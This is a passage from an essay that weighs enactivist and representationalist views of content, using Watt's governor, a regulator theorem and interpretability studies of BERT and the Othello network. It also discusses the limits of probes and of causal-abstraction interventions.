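The position allows more talk of representation than enactivism's reputation suggests. It is close to the causal-role view in requiring a real chain of causes behind each symbol, though it treats the symbol as shorthand for the chain. The two views differ more sharply about things outside the system. Varela used "in-formation" for the descriptions that meet his condition, and contrasted it with information in the ordinary sense, which he understood as a correspondence between a state and a given world. An observer may therefore use a symbol for the regular way a bacterium responds to sucrose, but the condition doesn't justify the further claim that some state in the bacterium is accurate because it matches the sugar outside.

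### Against recovering a pregiven world

Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the word "enactive" in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They rejected both the idea that perception recovers features of a world fully specified before anyone perceives it and the opposite idea that the mind projects a world of its own making.

Colour was their main example. A white page looks white at noon and under a yellow lamp, although it sends very different light to the eye. Two patches that send identical light to the eye can look different against different backgrounds. The visual system therefore cannot be recovering colour as a simple property of the light from a patch. Colour vision also varies between species. Most people have three types of colour receptor and pigeons have at least four, so pigeons probably distinguish colours along a dimension that people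 lack. Varela, Thompson and Rosch concluded that colours depend on a history of coupling between perceivers and their surroundings.

A realist can answer that the visual system estimates how surfaces reflect light, which is a fact about the surfaces, and that different animals estimate different aspects of it. This answer accounts for the white page but accounts less well for the boundaries people draw between red, yellow, green and blue, because the physics of reflection has no boundaries there. The example supports the claim that perceivers contribute to the categories they perceive, which is weaker than the claim that they recover nothing.

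The book also describes a simulation called Bittorio, a ring of cells that are each 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule. The ring floats in a random soup of 0s and 1s, and a cell that bumps into a 0 or 1 takes on its value. Under one rule, a single disturbance changes the ring's pattern and a second at the same place changes it back, so the pattern ends up different only after an odd number of disturbances. An observer might call the ring a detector of odd sequences, although nobody programmed it to detect anything. In the terms of Varela's earlier book, "detector of odd sequences" is a symbolic description, and the update rule gives the operational one.

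### The governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the best-known case for explaining cognition with coupled dynamics in his 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* His example was the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted to keep steam engines at a constant speed as the load and steam pressure varied.

An engineer could solve Watt's problem with a device that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction, adjusts the throttle valve and starts again. Such a device would need internal states that stand for the speed and for the error. Watt's governor works differently. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. Less steam gets through, the engine slows, and the arms drop again. The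 angle $\theta$ between the arms and the spindle obeys

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ the gearing between engine and spindle, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ the friction at the hinges. The terms on the right describe the outward swing, the pull of gravity and the damping. A second equation gives the change in engine speed, which depends on the valve and therefore on $\theta$. Because each equation contains the other's variable, the two systems are coupled, and neither changes without affecting the other.

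Van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed. One of his arguments was that the two correspond only when the system has settled. If nothing is changing, the equation reduces to

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,(n\omega)^2}$$

A spindle turning at 10 radians per second holds 25 cm arms at about 67 degrees, and one turning at 8 radians per second holds them at about 52 degrees. If a heavy load suddenly slows the spindle from 10 to 8, the arms are still near 67 degrees for a moment, so the angle depends on its own recent past as well as on the present speed. Van Gelder also argued that once we have the equations, calling the angle a representation does not help us predict anything more.

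William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses it to respond to the speed. Harding's three criteria support Bechtel. The angle carries information about the speed, the rest of the device uses that information, and just after the load arrives, the angle fits the wrong speed. Van Gelder counted this lag against representation, but we should expect it if the angle can misrepresent the speed. The governor does show that a device can regulate something without performing a sequence of calculations. Whether it does so without representing anything depends on how strictly "representation" is defined.

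### Evidence from coupled systems

If cognition consists of coupling between agent and environment, researchers should study the two together. They disturb the coupled system, for example by changing the load on the engine or the friction in the hinges, and check whether a model of the dynamics predicts the result. In *Biology of Language*, Maturana (1978) states the general standard that an explanation proposes a system that can serve as a model of the one that generates the phenomenon. Randall Beer applied this approach to simulated agents with small evolved networks.

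Studying a component alone can be misleading. Suppose an engineer takes the governor off the engine, spins it at a series of fixed speeds and records the arm angle at each one. The resulting table would make the angle look like a simple speed gauge. The engineer would never see the speed "hunt", or swing above and below its target, because hunting occurs only when the governor and the engine act on each other.

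Varela, Thompson and Rosch cite a well-known 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein disturbed a loop of this kind. They raised kittens in the dark, except during sessions when one kitten walked around and pulled another in a basket. Both saw similar things, but only the walking kitten's own movements controlled what it saw. Afterwards the walkers behaved normally, while the passengers failed at tasks that required them to guide their movements by sight. The experiment is good evidence that seeing develops through acting, but it doesn't count against internal content, because the walkers may have learned an internal model that predicts how the view changes with each step.

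### The hard problem of content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin shifted the burden of proof by asking where content is supposed to come from, which they called the hard problem of content. Scientists can easily make sense of information as covariation, as when the number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age. But content can be true or false, and tree rings are neither. If a drought leaves a tree one ring short, only the forester who counts the rings can be mistaken about its age.

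Defenders of content face a dilemma. If "information" means covariation, it is scientifically respectable but isn't yet content. If it means something that can be true or false, they have to explain how it arises from covariation and other natural facts.

The argument succeeds against anyone who infers content directly from decodability, and most of the philosophers discussed so far would agree. It is less decisive against teleosemantics. Hutto and Myin accept that natural selection directs the frog's snapping at certain targets, so that a snap at a pellet is a kind of failure. They conclude that the frog's state has no content, because selection doesn't determine whether the target is "food" or "small dark moving thing". A defender of teleosemantics can conclude instead that the content is coarse. Both sides agree about how the frog works and how it evolved.

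Hutto and Myin think content arises in social practices, above all language, in which people hold one another to standards of truth. They claim that more basic kinds of perceiving and acting do not involve content.

### A good regulator theorem for embodied agents

The enactive view seems to conflict with an old result in cybernetics. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If they were right, an animal that keeps its body temperature steady would need a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the original proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", and that research on artificial life has produced many agents that manage their tasks with no apparent model. They prove a theorem that holds for every regulator,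 but it uses a different notion of a model.

They assume that the agent and environment change in discrete steps and without randomness. An agent in state $x$ takes the action $r(x)$. The environment, in state $y$, then moves to a new state $y'$ and sends the agent a sensor value $s$, so that $(y',s) = e(y, r(x))$. The agent then moves to the state $u(x,s)$. An observer chooses a good set $G$ of combined states $(x,y)$, such as all those in which a room is at a comfortable temperature. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

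The observer can now read beliefs off $R$. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

To count as beliefs, these sets have to change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. Someone who knows that the environment is in one of several states, takes an action and then receives a sensor value can work out which new states are possible. Virgo and colleagues require the agent's next belief to include all of them:

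$$\{\,y' : (y',s) = e(y, r(x)) \text{ for some } y \in \psi(x)\,\} \subseteq \psi(u(x,s))$$

The next belief may also include further states, because they allow an agent to forget.

The proof restates the condition that the system never leaves $R$, which means that whenever $(x,y)$ is in $R$, the next combined state is too. Replacing "$(x,y)$ is in $R$" with "$y$ is in $\psi(x)$" turns this condition into the rule for updating beliefs. The good set $G$ gives the agent a goal for each of its states, and since $R$ lies inside $G$, the agent's beliefs always imply that its goal is met. An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having a model of its environment, updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that it is succeeding.

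A thermostat controls a room that can only be at 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees. In each step the temperature rises by one degree if the heater is on and falls by one if it is off, unless that would take it outside this range. The thermostat then switches off if the room is at 20 or above and on if it is colder. If the observer counts 19 and 20 degrees as good, $R$ consists of the combined states "on, 19" and "off, 20", which follow each other forever. When the thermostat is on, the observer can say that it believes the room is at 19 degrees, and when it is off, that it believes the room is at 20.

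These beliefs depend on the observer's choices. An observer who wants only to keep the temperature between 18 and 21 can put all eight combinations into $R$. Under that interpretation, the same thermostat believes only that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence. On their account, an observer decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and which set $R$ to use, so the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. But the observer can't choose freely, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the dynamics.

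The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has a single state and no sensors. An observer can say that it believes the door is in one of the states in $R$, and that this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They place a detective at the other extreme, whose beliefs change with each clue and witness in ways that matter to solving the case. They do not yet have a measure of how far a given agent is from the doorstop case.

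The theorem gives enactivists models that arise from the dynamics and need not explain them. Virgo and colleagues also note that an organism that regulates only itself still gets a model of its environment, and they see a possible link to the enactive idea that meaning comes from self-maintenance. But because an observer can always attribute a model to a successful agent, enactivists can no longer present such an agent "without a model" as a plain empirical discovery. Researchers still have to show in each case whether the attributed beliefs vary with the agent's state in a way that contributes to its success.

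The theorem also does little to explain error. As long as the system stays in $R$, the true state of the environment is among those the agent "believes" possible. The agent can have a false belief only if the system starts outside $R$. If our thermostat is on while the room is at 20 degrees, the first observer has to say that it wrongly believes the room is at 19, and the room then overshoots to 21. The observer's choice of $R$ sets the standard that makes this an error, so the theorem doesn't solve Hutto and Myin's hard problem.

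### Absent and abstract things

Bacteria, governors and thermostats respond to things that are currently affecting them. In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that other tasks are "representation-hungry". Some of these tasks involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. A person deciding in January where to spend August isn't coupled to August. Others involve properties whose instances have no physical feature in common. Someone picking out every object in a room that was once a gift has to treat a vase and a bicycle alike, although nothing about their shape or surface distinguishes them from the other objects. In both kinds of task, it seems something inside the person has to stand in for what the senses can't supply.

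Enactivists can reply that coupling leaves lasting changes in an animal, so past encounters can shape its behaviour without a stored record of them, just as a worn shoe fits a foot without containing a description of it. This reply works well for habits and skills, but less well for a choice between two holidays a person has never taken, because the person has to respond to differences between possibilities and not just to traces of the past. Hutto and Myin have a better answer for people, since they accept that anyone who has mastered a language can have contentful thoughts. This makes their view more modest, and animals that plan ahead without language remain the hard case.

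### Enactivism and mechanisms

*Enactivism Meets Mechanism* (2023) argues that enactivism is compatible with mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a capacity by finding the organised parts responsible for it. The two can seem to conflict because those parts are often in the brain, while enactivists emphasise the whole organism and its surroundings. But according to the paper, mechanistic explanations are neither narrow nor reductive, and they are compatible with plausible versions of emergence and downward causation, the influence of a whole on its parts. Enactive ideas can also suggest where to look for mechanisms.

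The governor supports this. Its mechanism includes the spindle, the arms, the valve and the engine. The equations for their motion predict how the speed will change, and describing how the parts fit together explains why those equations hold, so the two accounts don't compete.

The paper finds a possible disagreement about the boundaries of cognition. If a person multiplies two long numbers on a sheet of paper, one researcher might count the sheet as part of the mechanism and another might treat it as a source of input. The choice affects which experiments seem relevant, but it doesn't settle whether the mechanism contains content. However, the philosopher Matej Kohar argues that mechanistic explanations have no place for content.

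### Two theses and what they imply for networks

Enactivists often hold both that only autonomous, living or embodied systems have cognition and that explaining cognition doesn't require content. A person can accept either thesis without the other. The governor is a model for explanation without content, though it isn't alive. Someone could also believe that only living things think and that their thoughts have content.

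Varela defended the restriction to living systems, holding that there can be no disembodied theory of life, that simulations can help but cannot recreate life, and that all functionalist approaches would fail. But in a 1987 passage that Whitaker quotes, he and Maturana write that it is entirely reasonable to define a machine by its inputs and outputs if someone designed it around the way people interact with it. They objected to describing the brain this way because nobody designed it. Their criticism of information processing therefore doesn't automatically extend to an artificial network, whose engineers choose its inputs and outputs.

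In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rafiee and Sutton apply enactive ideas to AI. They judge perception by how skilfully an agent deals with its environment rather than by how faithfully it represents it. Following a 2024 paper by Goddu and colleagues, they describe a system that has learned from observation to predict the sequence of a traffic light. When the light breaks, the system has no other way to cope, whereas an enactive agent could investigate or intervene. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions, comes closer to the enactive ideal, though Rafiee and Sutton think it still lacks key elements.

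They also say that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without external signals. This is misleading as a statement about ability, because a model working as an agent can run the code it has written, read the errors and correct them. The test results come from outside the model, just as sugar reaches a bacterium from outside. Their more defensible point is that people set the standards of success for a language model, whereas a bacterium that starves fails by its own standard.

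The experiments on subject–verb agreement do not depend on whether a language model has cognition. Someone who is certain that it has none can still accept that replacing the activations in Yao and colleagues' circuit changes the model's preference from "are" to "is". The thesis about content does affect how to report such a result. On Varela's terms, "the plural mark" is acceptable shorthand if researchers can replace it, on request, with the chain of components that leads from the noun to the verb. This condition applies to a network only by analogy, because a network has no operational closure like a cell's, but it is still demanding. Yao and colleagues' incomplete circuit meets part of it, whereas a researcher who has only trained a probe cannot name any chain from the decoded state to the verb.

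## When information is present, does the network use it?

Suppose a probe recovers the subject's grammatical number from some layer of a language model. This result is compatible with all four views, and on each of them it matters whether the model uses the information. As the bracket-closing networks showed, a probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the property it recovers. The probe may compute the property itself from activations that contain only the information needed to derive it. Or the property may be explicitly present in the activations but unused by the rest of the network.

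Stronger probes make the first problem worse. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task the input determines. For instance, if the activations only list the moves of a chess game, the probe could learn the rules of chess and reconstruct the board.

The second problem also occurs in brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

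### Did the probe do the work?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. They then invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these labels right only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

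| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the largest one memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

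*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives a word the same label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the control may be too easy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the probe and the labels. A probe that memorises thousands of words needs a long description, so it scores badly. Both papers improve the measurement of what a layer contains, but neither tests whether the network uses that information.

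### Information the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) probed networks for a property that couldn't help with the task the networks were trained on. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues started with 392,702 sentence pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help with the task on these pairs because it never varies. The researchers trained other networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense.

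In one type of network, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training, compared with 50% by chance. Results for the number of the subject were similar, at 78.8% and 79.5%. Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, the lists of numbers representing each word, which other researchers had trained on other text. When the networks started from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it still depended little on whether tense was useful for the task.

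Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task with strings of letters and inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The letter didn't affect the right answer, yet a probe could detect which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information. The experiments show that high probe accuracy doesn't mean a task requires the information, but they can't show how much unused information a large language model carries, because all of these networks were small by current standards.

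### Removing the property

A more direct test deletes the information and checks what the model can no longer do. Harding's criterion of use calls for this kind of intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's final layer and deleted the directions it used. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then tested how accurately BERT could identify the words from what remained. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT was about 94% accurate.

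| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Deleting information about parts of speech hurt BERT's performance far more than deleting random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information. Information about where phrases start was easy to decode, but BERT did slightly better without it. BERT may still use it in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues masked words and had BERT predict them from context, deleting phrase-start information from some middle layers slightly reduced accuracy. Researchers who claim that information is unused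 therefore need to specify where in the network it is unused.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but their control experiment provides little support for this conclusion. Their procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting the same number of random dimensions reduced accuracy nearly as much. When the words to be predicted were hidden from the model, accuracy fell to 4.67% in both cases.

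Deletion can also miss information, because it removes only what linear probes can find, and later layers may recover the rest. After Elazar and colleagues deleted parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared two newer, more precise methods with the original procedure. With the original, random deletion hurt the model more than targeted deletion in two cases out of three. This never happened with the newer methods.

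### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's random word labels to part-of-speech probes, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

Some recent work adapts the control to a specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when patched in. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The labels also come from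 interventions, so they tie the probes more closely to what the network uses than labels such as "noun" would.

### The Othello network

Researchers have applied all of these steps to one small network. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns each square.

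In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The model received only lists of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that open with C5 predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

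Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. This supports the claim that the board is decodable, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probe may have computed the board itself. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so training the network had at least made the board much easier to recover.

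In "Emergent World Representations", Li et al. tested whether a network trained on Othello games uses the board state that a probe can decode from its activations. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square as having a different owner, then let the network continue. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. The average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06 against 2.59. The network could hardly have found the right moves for those boards from memorised sequences. These results support the causal claim that changing the activations in this way changes the predicted moves as a change to the board would.

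*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction means "black" throughout a game. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation, with 0.10 errors on average. This largely answers the worry about powerful probes, and shows that a probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

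Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares the players have already used. After this step, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time.

### One board or many local rules?

The evidence is mixed on whether the network first builds the board and then reads the legal moves from it. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Yet editing the board still worked in the endgame, with 0.112 errors on average. They suggest that the network has several circuits, including shortcuts that don't need the whole board.

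Many neurons follow local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule from earlier work: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it can be wrong. Singh and colleagues fitted short decision trees to the neurons and found that 913 of the 2,048 in one layer followed such rules closely.

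Singh and colleagues also tested what the neurons do. A move can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs or because of a row, so they ablated the neurons for one such line. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that line made the move legal, and in 0.8% of positions where a different line did. The neurons therefore have the specific effect that their rules suggest, but in most positions something else kept the probability from falling that far.

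Local rules are compatible with a decodable board, since they take the states of squares as inputs, but they count against the idea that one compact procedure computes the whole board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) sets a stricter standard, describing a world model as a mapping that ideally preserves the world's structure. A network with such a model should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a version trained on championship games fails this test, because it accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes on the network trained on random games can separate legal from illegal moves, but they leave the question of causes to future work.

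Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello networks use the board state when they learn a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few examples. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not pretrained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained networks were especially likely to confuse boards that had the same legal moves.

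These results make it doubtful that the network has a general-purpose board representation that any new task can draw on. They don't contradict the interventions, which test what the original network computes rather than how it changes with further training.

Results from chess are even less favourable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and had an opponent play legal moves chosen to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If a model relied on the board the probe decoded, this strategy should have led it to make illegal moves. Against one model trained on 10 million random games, the strategy led to an illegal move in 54% of games, while random moves did so in 67%. Only 14% of the illegal moves the strategy produced would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. Balogh and Jelasity conclude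 that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the models. However, their probes used only the last layer, and a model may use the board only in earlier layers, as BERT may do with phrase boundaries.

### From causal influence to a causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish three things that interventions can help establish. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the mechanism's organisation is how these roles depend on one another. Inferring a component's role from its relevance is difficult because the rest of the system reacts when a researcher disturbs one part.

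If neuroscientists suddenly silence a certain brain region involved in song in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing deteriorates for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect exaggerates what the region contributes to singing.

In a language model, the reaction to ablation can instead hide a component's contribution. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads and found that later components partly made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The amount varied from one input to another. Suppose a head adds 2 units to the score of "are", and ablating it causes a later head to add 1.5 units more than usual. The score falls by only 0.5, so the first head looks a quarter as important as it normally is. Unlike the finch's recovery,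 which takes time, self-repair happens within a single run and doesn't change the network's weights.

Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the proposed operation, then deriving predictions from it, including what should not change. Singh and colleagues' comparison of two lines of discs follows this pattern.

Learning how a network is organised takes combinations of interventions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity on both sides of a motor region predicted which movement would follow. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. Either side can therefore hold the plan, and an undisturbed side can restore the other.

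A similar experiment could clarify the endgame in Othello. Researchers could disable the board directions and a suspected shortcut separately, then together. If accuracy collapsed only when both were disabled, either route could compensate for the loss of the other.

### How the four views read this evidence

On the causal-role view, the Othello interventions come close to establishing representation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from them that the linearly represented board state causally determines the network's output. BERT's final layer carries information about phrase boundaries but doesn't use it to predict words, so on this view it doesn't represent them for that task. The view also requires the states to fit into an algorithm, and "build the board, then find the legal moves" describes only part of what the Othello network does. The evidence is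 therefore stronger that the network represents who owns particular squares than that it has a unified model of the board.

If a representation's content depends on its function, it also matters what training reinforced. In Othello, tracking who owns each square helped the network predict legal moves, so this is plausibly the function of the states for squares. But each prediction depends only on which moves are legal, and the boards that Vafa and colleagues' networks confused tended to be those with the same legal moves. The function may therefore be to track enough of the board to find the next move. Ravichander and colleagues' networks are a simpler case, because training on past-tense sentences gave tense no function. If the decodable information about tense has a function, it must come from the earlier training of the word embeddings.

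Under the operational view, these are separate results. A linear probe can read the squares, and adding certain vectors changes the predicted moves to fit an altered board. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, which grades published claims about networks, takes a similar approach, rating the evidence for the Othello board as "causally suggestive" and warning that "world model" implies more than linear decodability. It gives claims based only on probes its lowest rating, "proposed".

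Under Varela's version of the enactive view, researchers could use "the board" as shorthand for a chain of causes from the list of moves to the prediction. They know some of the links, such as the attention heads that pass on which squares are occupied and the neurons that respond to particular lines of discs, but they can't yet describe the whole chain. Hutto and Myin could accept every link and still ask what makes any of these states true or false. The finch and mouse cases fit the enactive approach better than any probe result, because in both a part's contribution depends on how the rest of the system responds.

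## Does a successful intervention find a variable the network itself uses?

When Li and colleagues edited the board state represented inside the Othello network, its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Many interventions are less direct. They use an alignment map that distributed alignment search has trained to produce the predicted effects. This raises a concern similar to the one about powerful probes, because a flexible map might produce those effects by a route that the network never uses.

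### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Geiger and colleagues used only rotations as maps. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the map to be any one-to-one function from a layer's activations to an equal number of new coordinates. They proved that some map of this kind fits any algorithm to any network, under five assumptions:

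1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
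5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, which use only values that some input would produce. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies Assumption 2 with probability one, if we ignore rounding. They also fed 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

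The proof relies on a layer having uncountably many possible activations, of which inputs produce only countably many. Suppose there are only two inputs, the sentence about the key and the sentence about the keys. The map gives their activations the codes (1, 1) and (2, 2), so either coordinate alone identifies the sentence. The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, and the second records everything else. Copying the first coordinate from the sentence about the keys into the sentence about the key gives the code (2, 1), which neither sentence produces. The algorithm requires "are" in this case, so the map translates (2, 1) into activations that no input produces and from which the network would write "are". Assumption 3 guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them to give every new combination its own, so every swap has the predicted effect.

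This construction doesn't depend on how the network gets its answers, because the map already contains the right response to every swap, like a look-up table. A rotation can't do this, because it moves all the activations together and can't send each combination to its own place.

### What trained maps can do

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks, which can run backwards to recover the original activations.

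The first experiment used the matching-pairs task. With rotations, accuracy for the two equality relations fell in later layers, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect at every layer. The choice of map therefore determines whether a researcher would conclude that the third layer still keeps the two relations separate. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

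For one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) even with non-linear maps. A map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million, its accuracy stayed at or below 55% even on the training examples. The map was probably too small to express the function that the theorem describes.

In a second set of experiments, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In this task, a model might read that Juana and Kristi found a mango, and then have to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learn the task. With non-linear maps, however, interchange intervention accuracy was 100%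 in models of every size before training, when their weights were still random.

These random models violate assumption 5, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The result is more troubling because the models couldn't do the task at all, so the competence that appeared under intervention must have come largely from the map.

The complexity of the map required for a successful intervention may still be informative. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the inference that training taught the model to store the order of the names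 linearly, although they find it tempting.

Researchers must choose which maps to allow, a problem called the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks sometimes store information this way. But they will find whatever algorithm they look for if they allow every map. Between these extremes, they have to trade accuracy against complexity, and they have no principle for doing so. Researchers working on probes faced the same trade-off and never settled it.

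### Control and generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction empty. They argue that a good alignment is useful because it lets researchers control the network's output by setting a variable. It also generalises, correctly predicting the effects of swaps on inputs not used to find it.

The map in the proof does badly by this standard. To build it, someone would have to know in advance what the algorithm requires after every swap and which activations make the network give that answer, so they could never learn anything new from it. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. One of their experiments supports the appeal to generalisation. A map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set.

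However, the perfect scores in random networks were also on sentences outside the training set, so a map can generalise to new arrangements of familiar material without describing anything the network does. Generalisation can therefore support the claim only if the test inputs differ from the training examples in some way that matters. Control over the network's output is even weaker evidence, because the maps let the experimenters fully control which name a random network produced.

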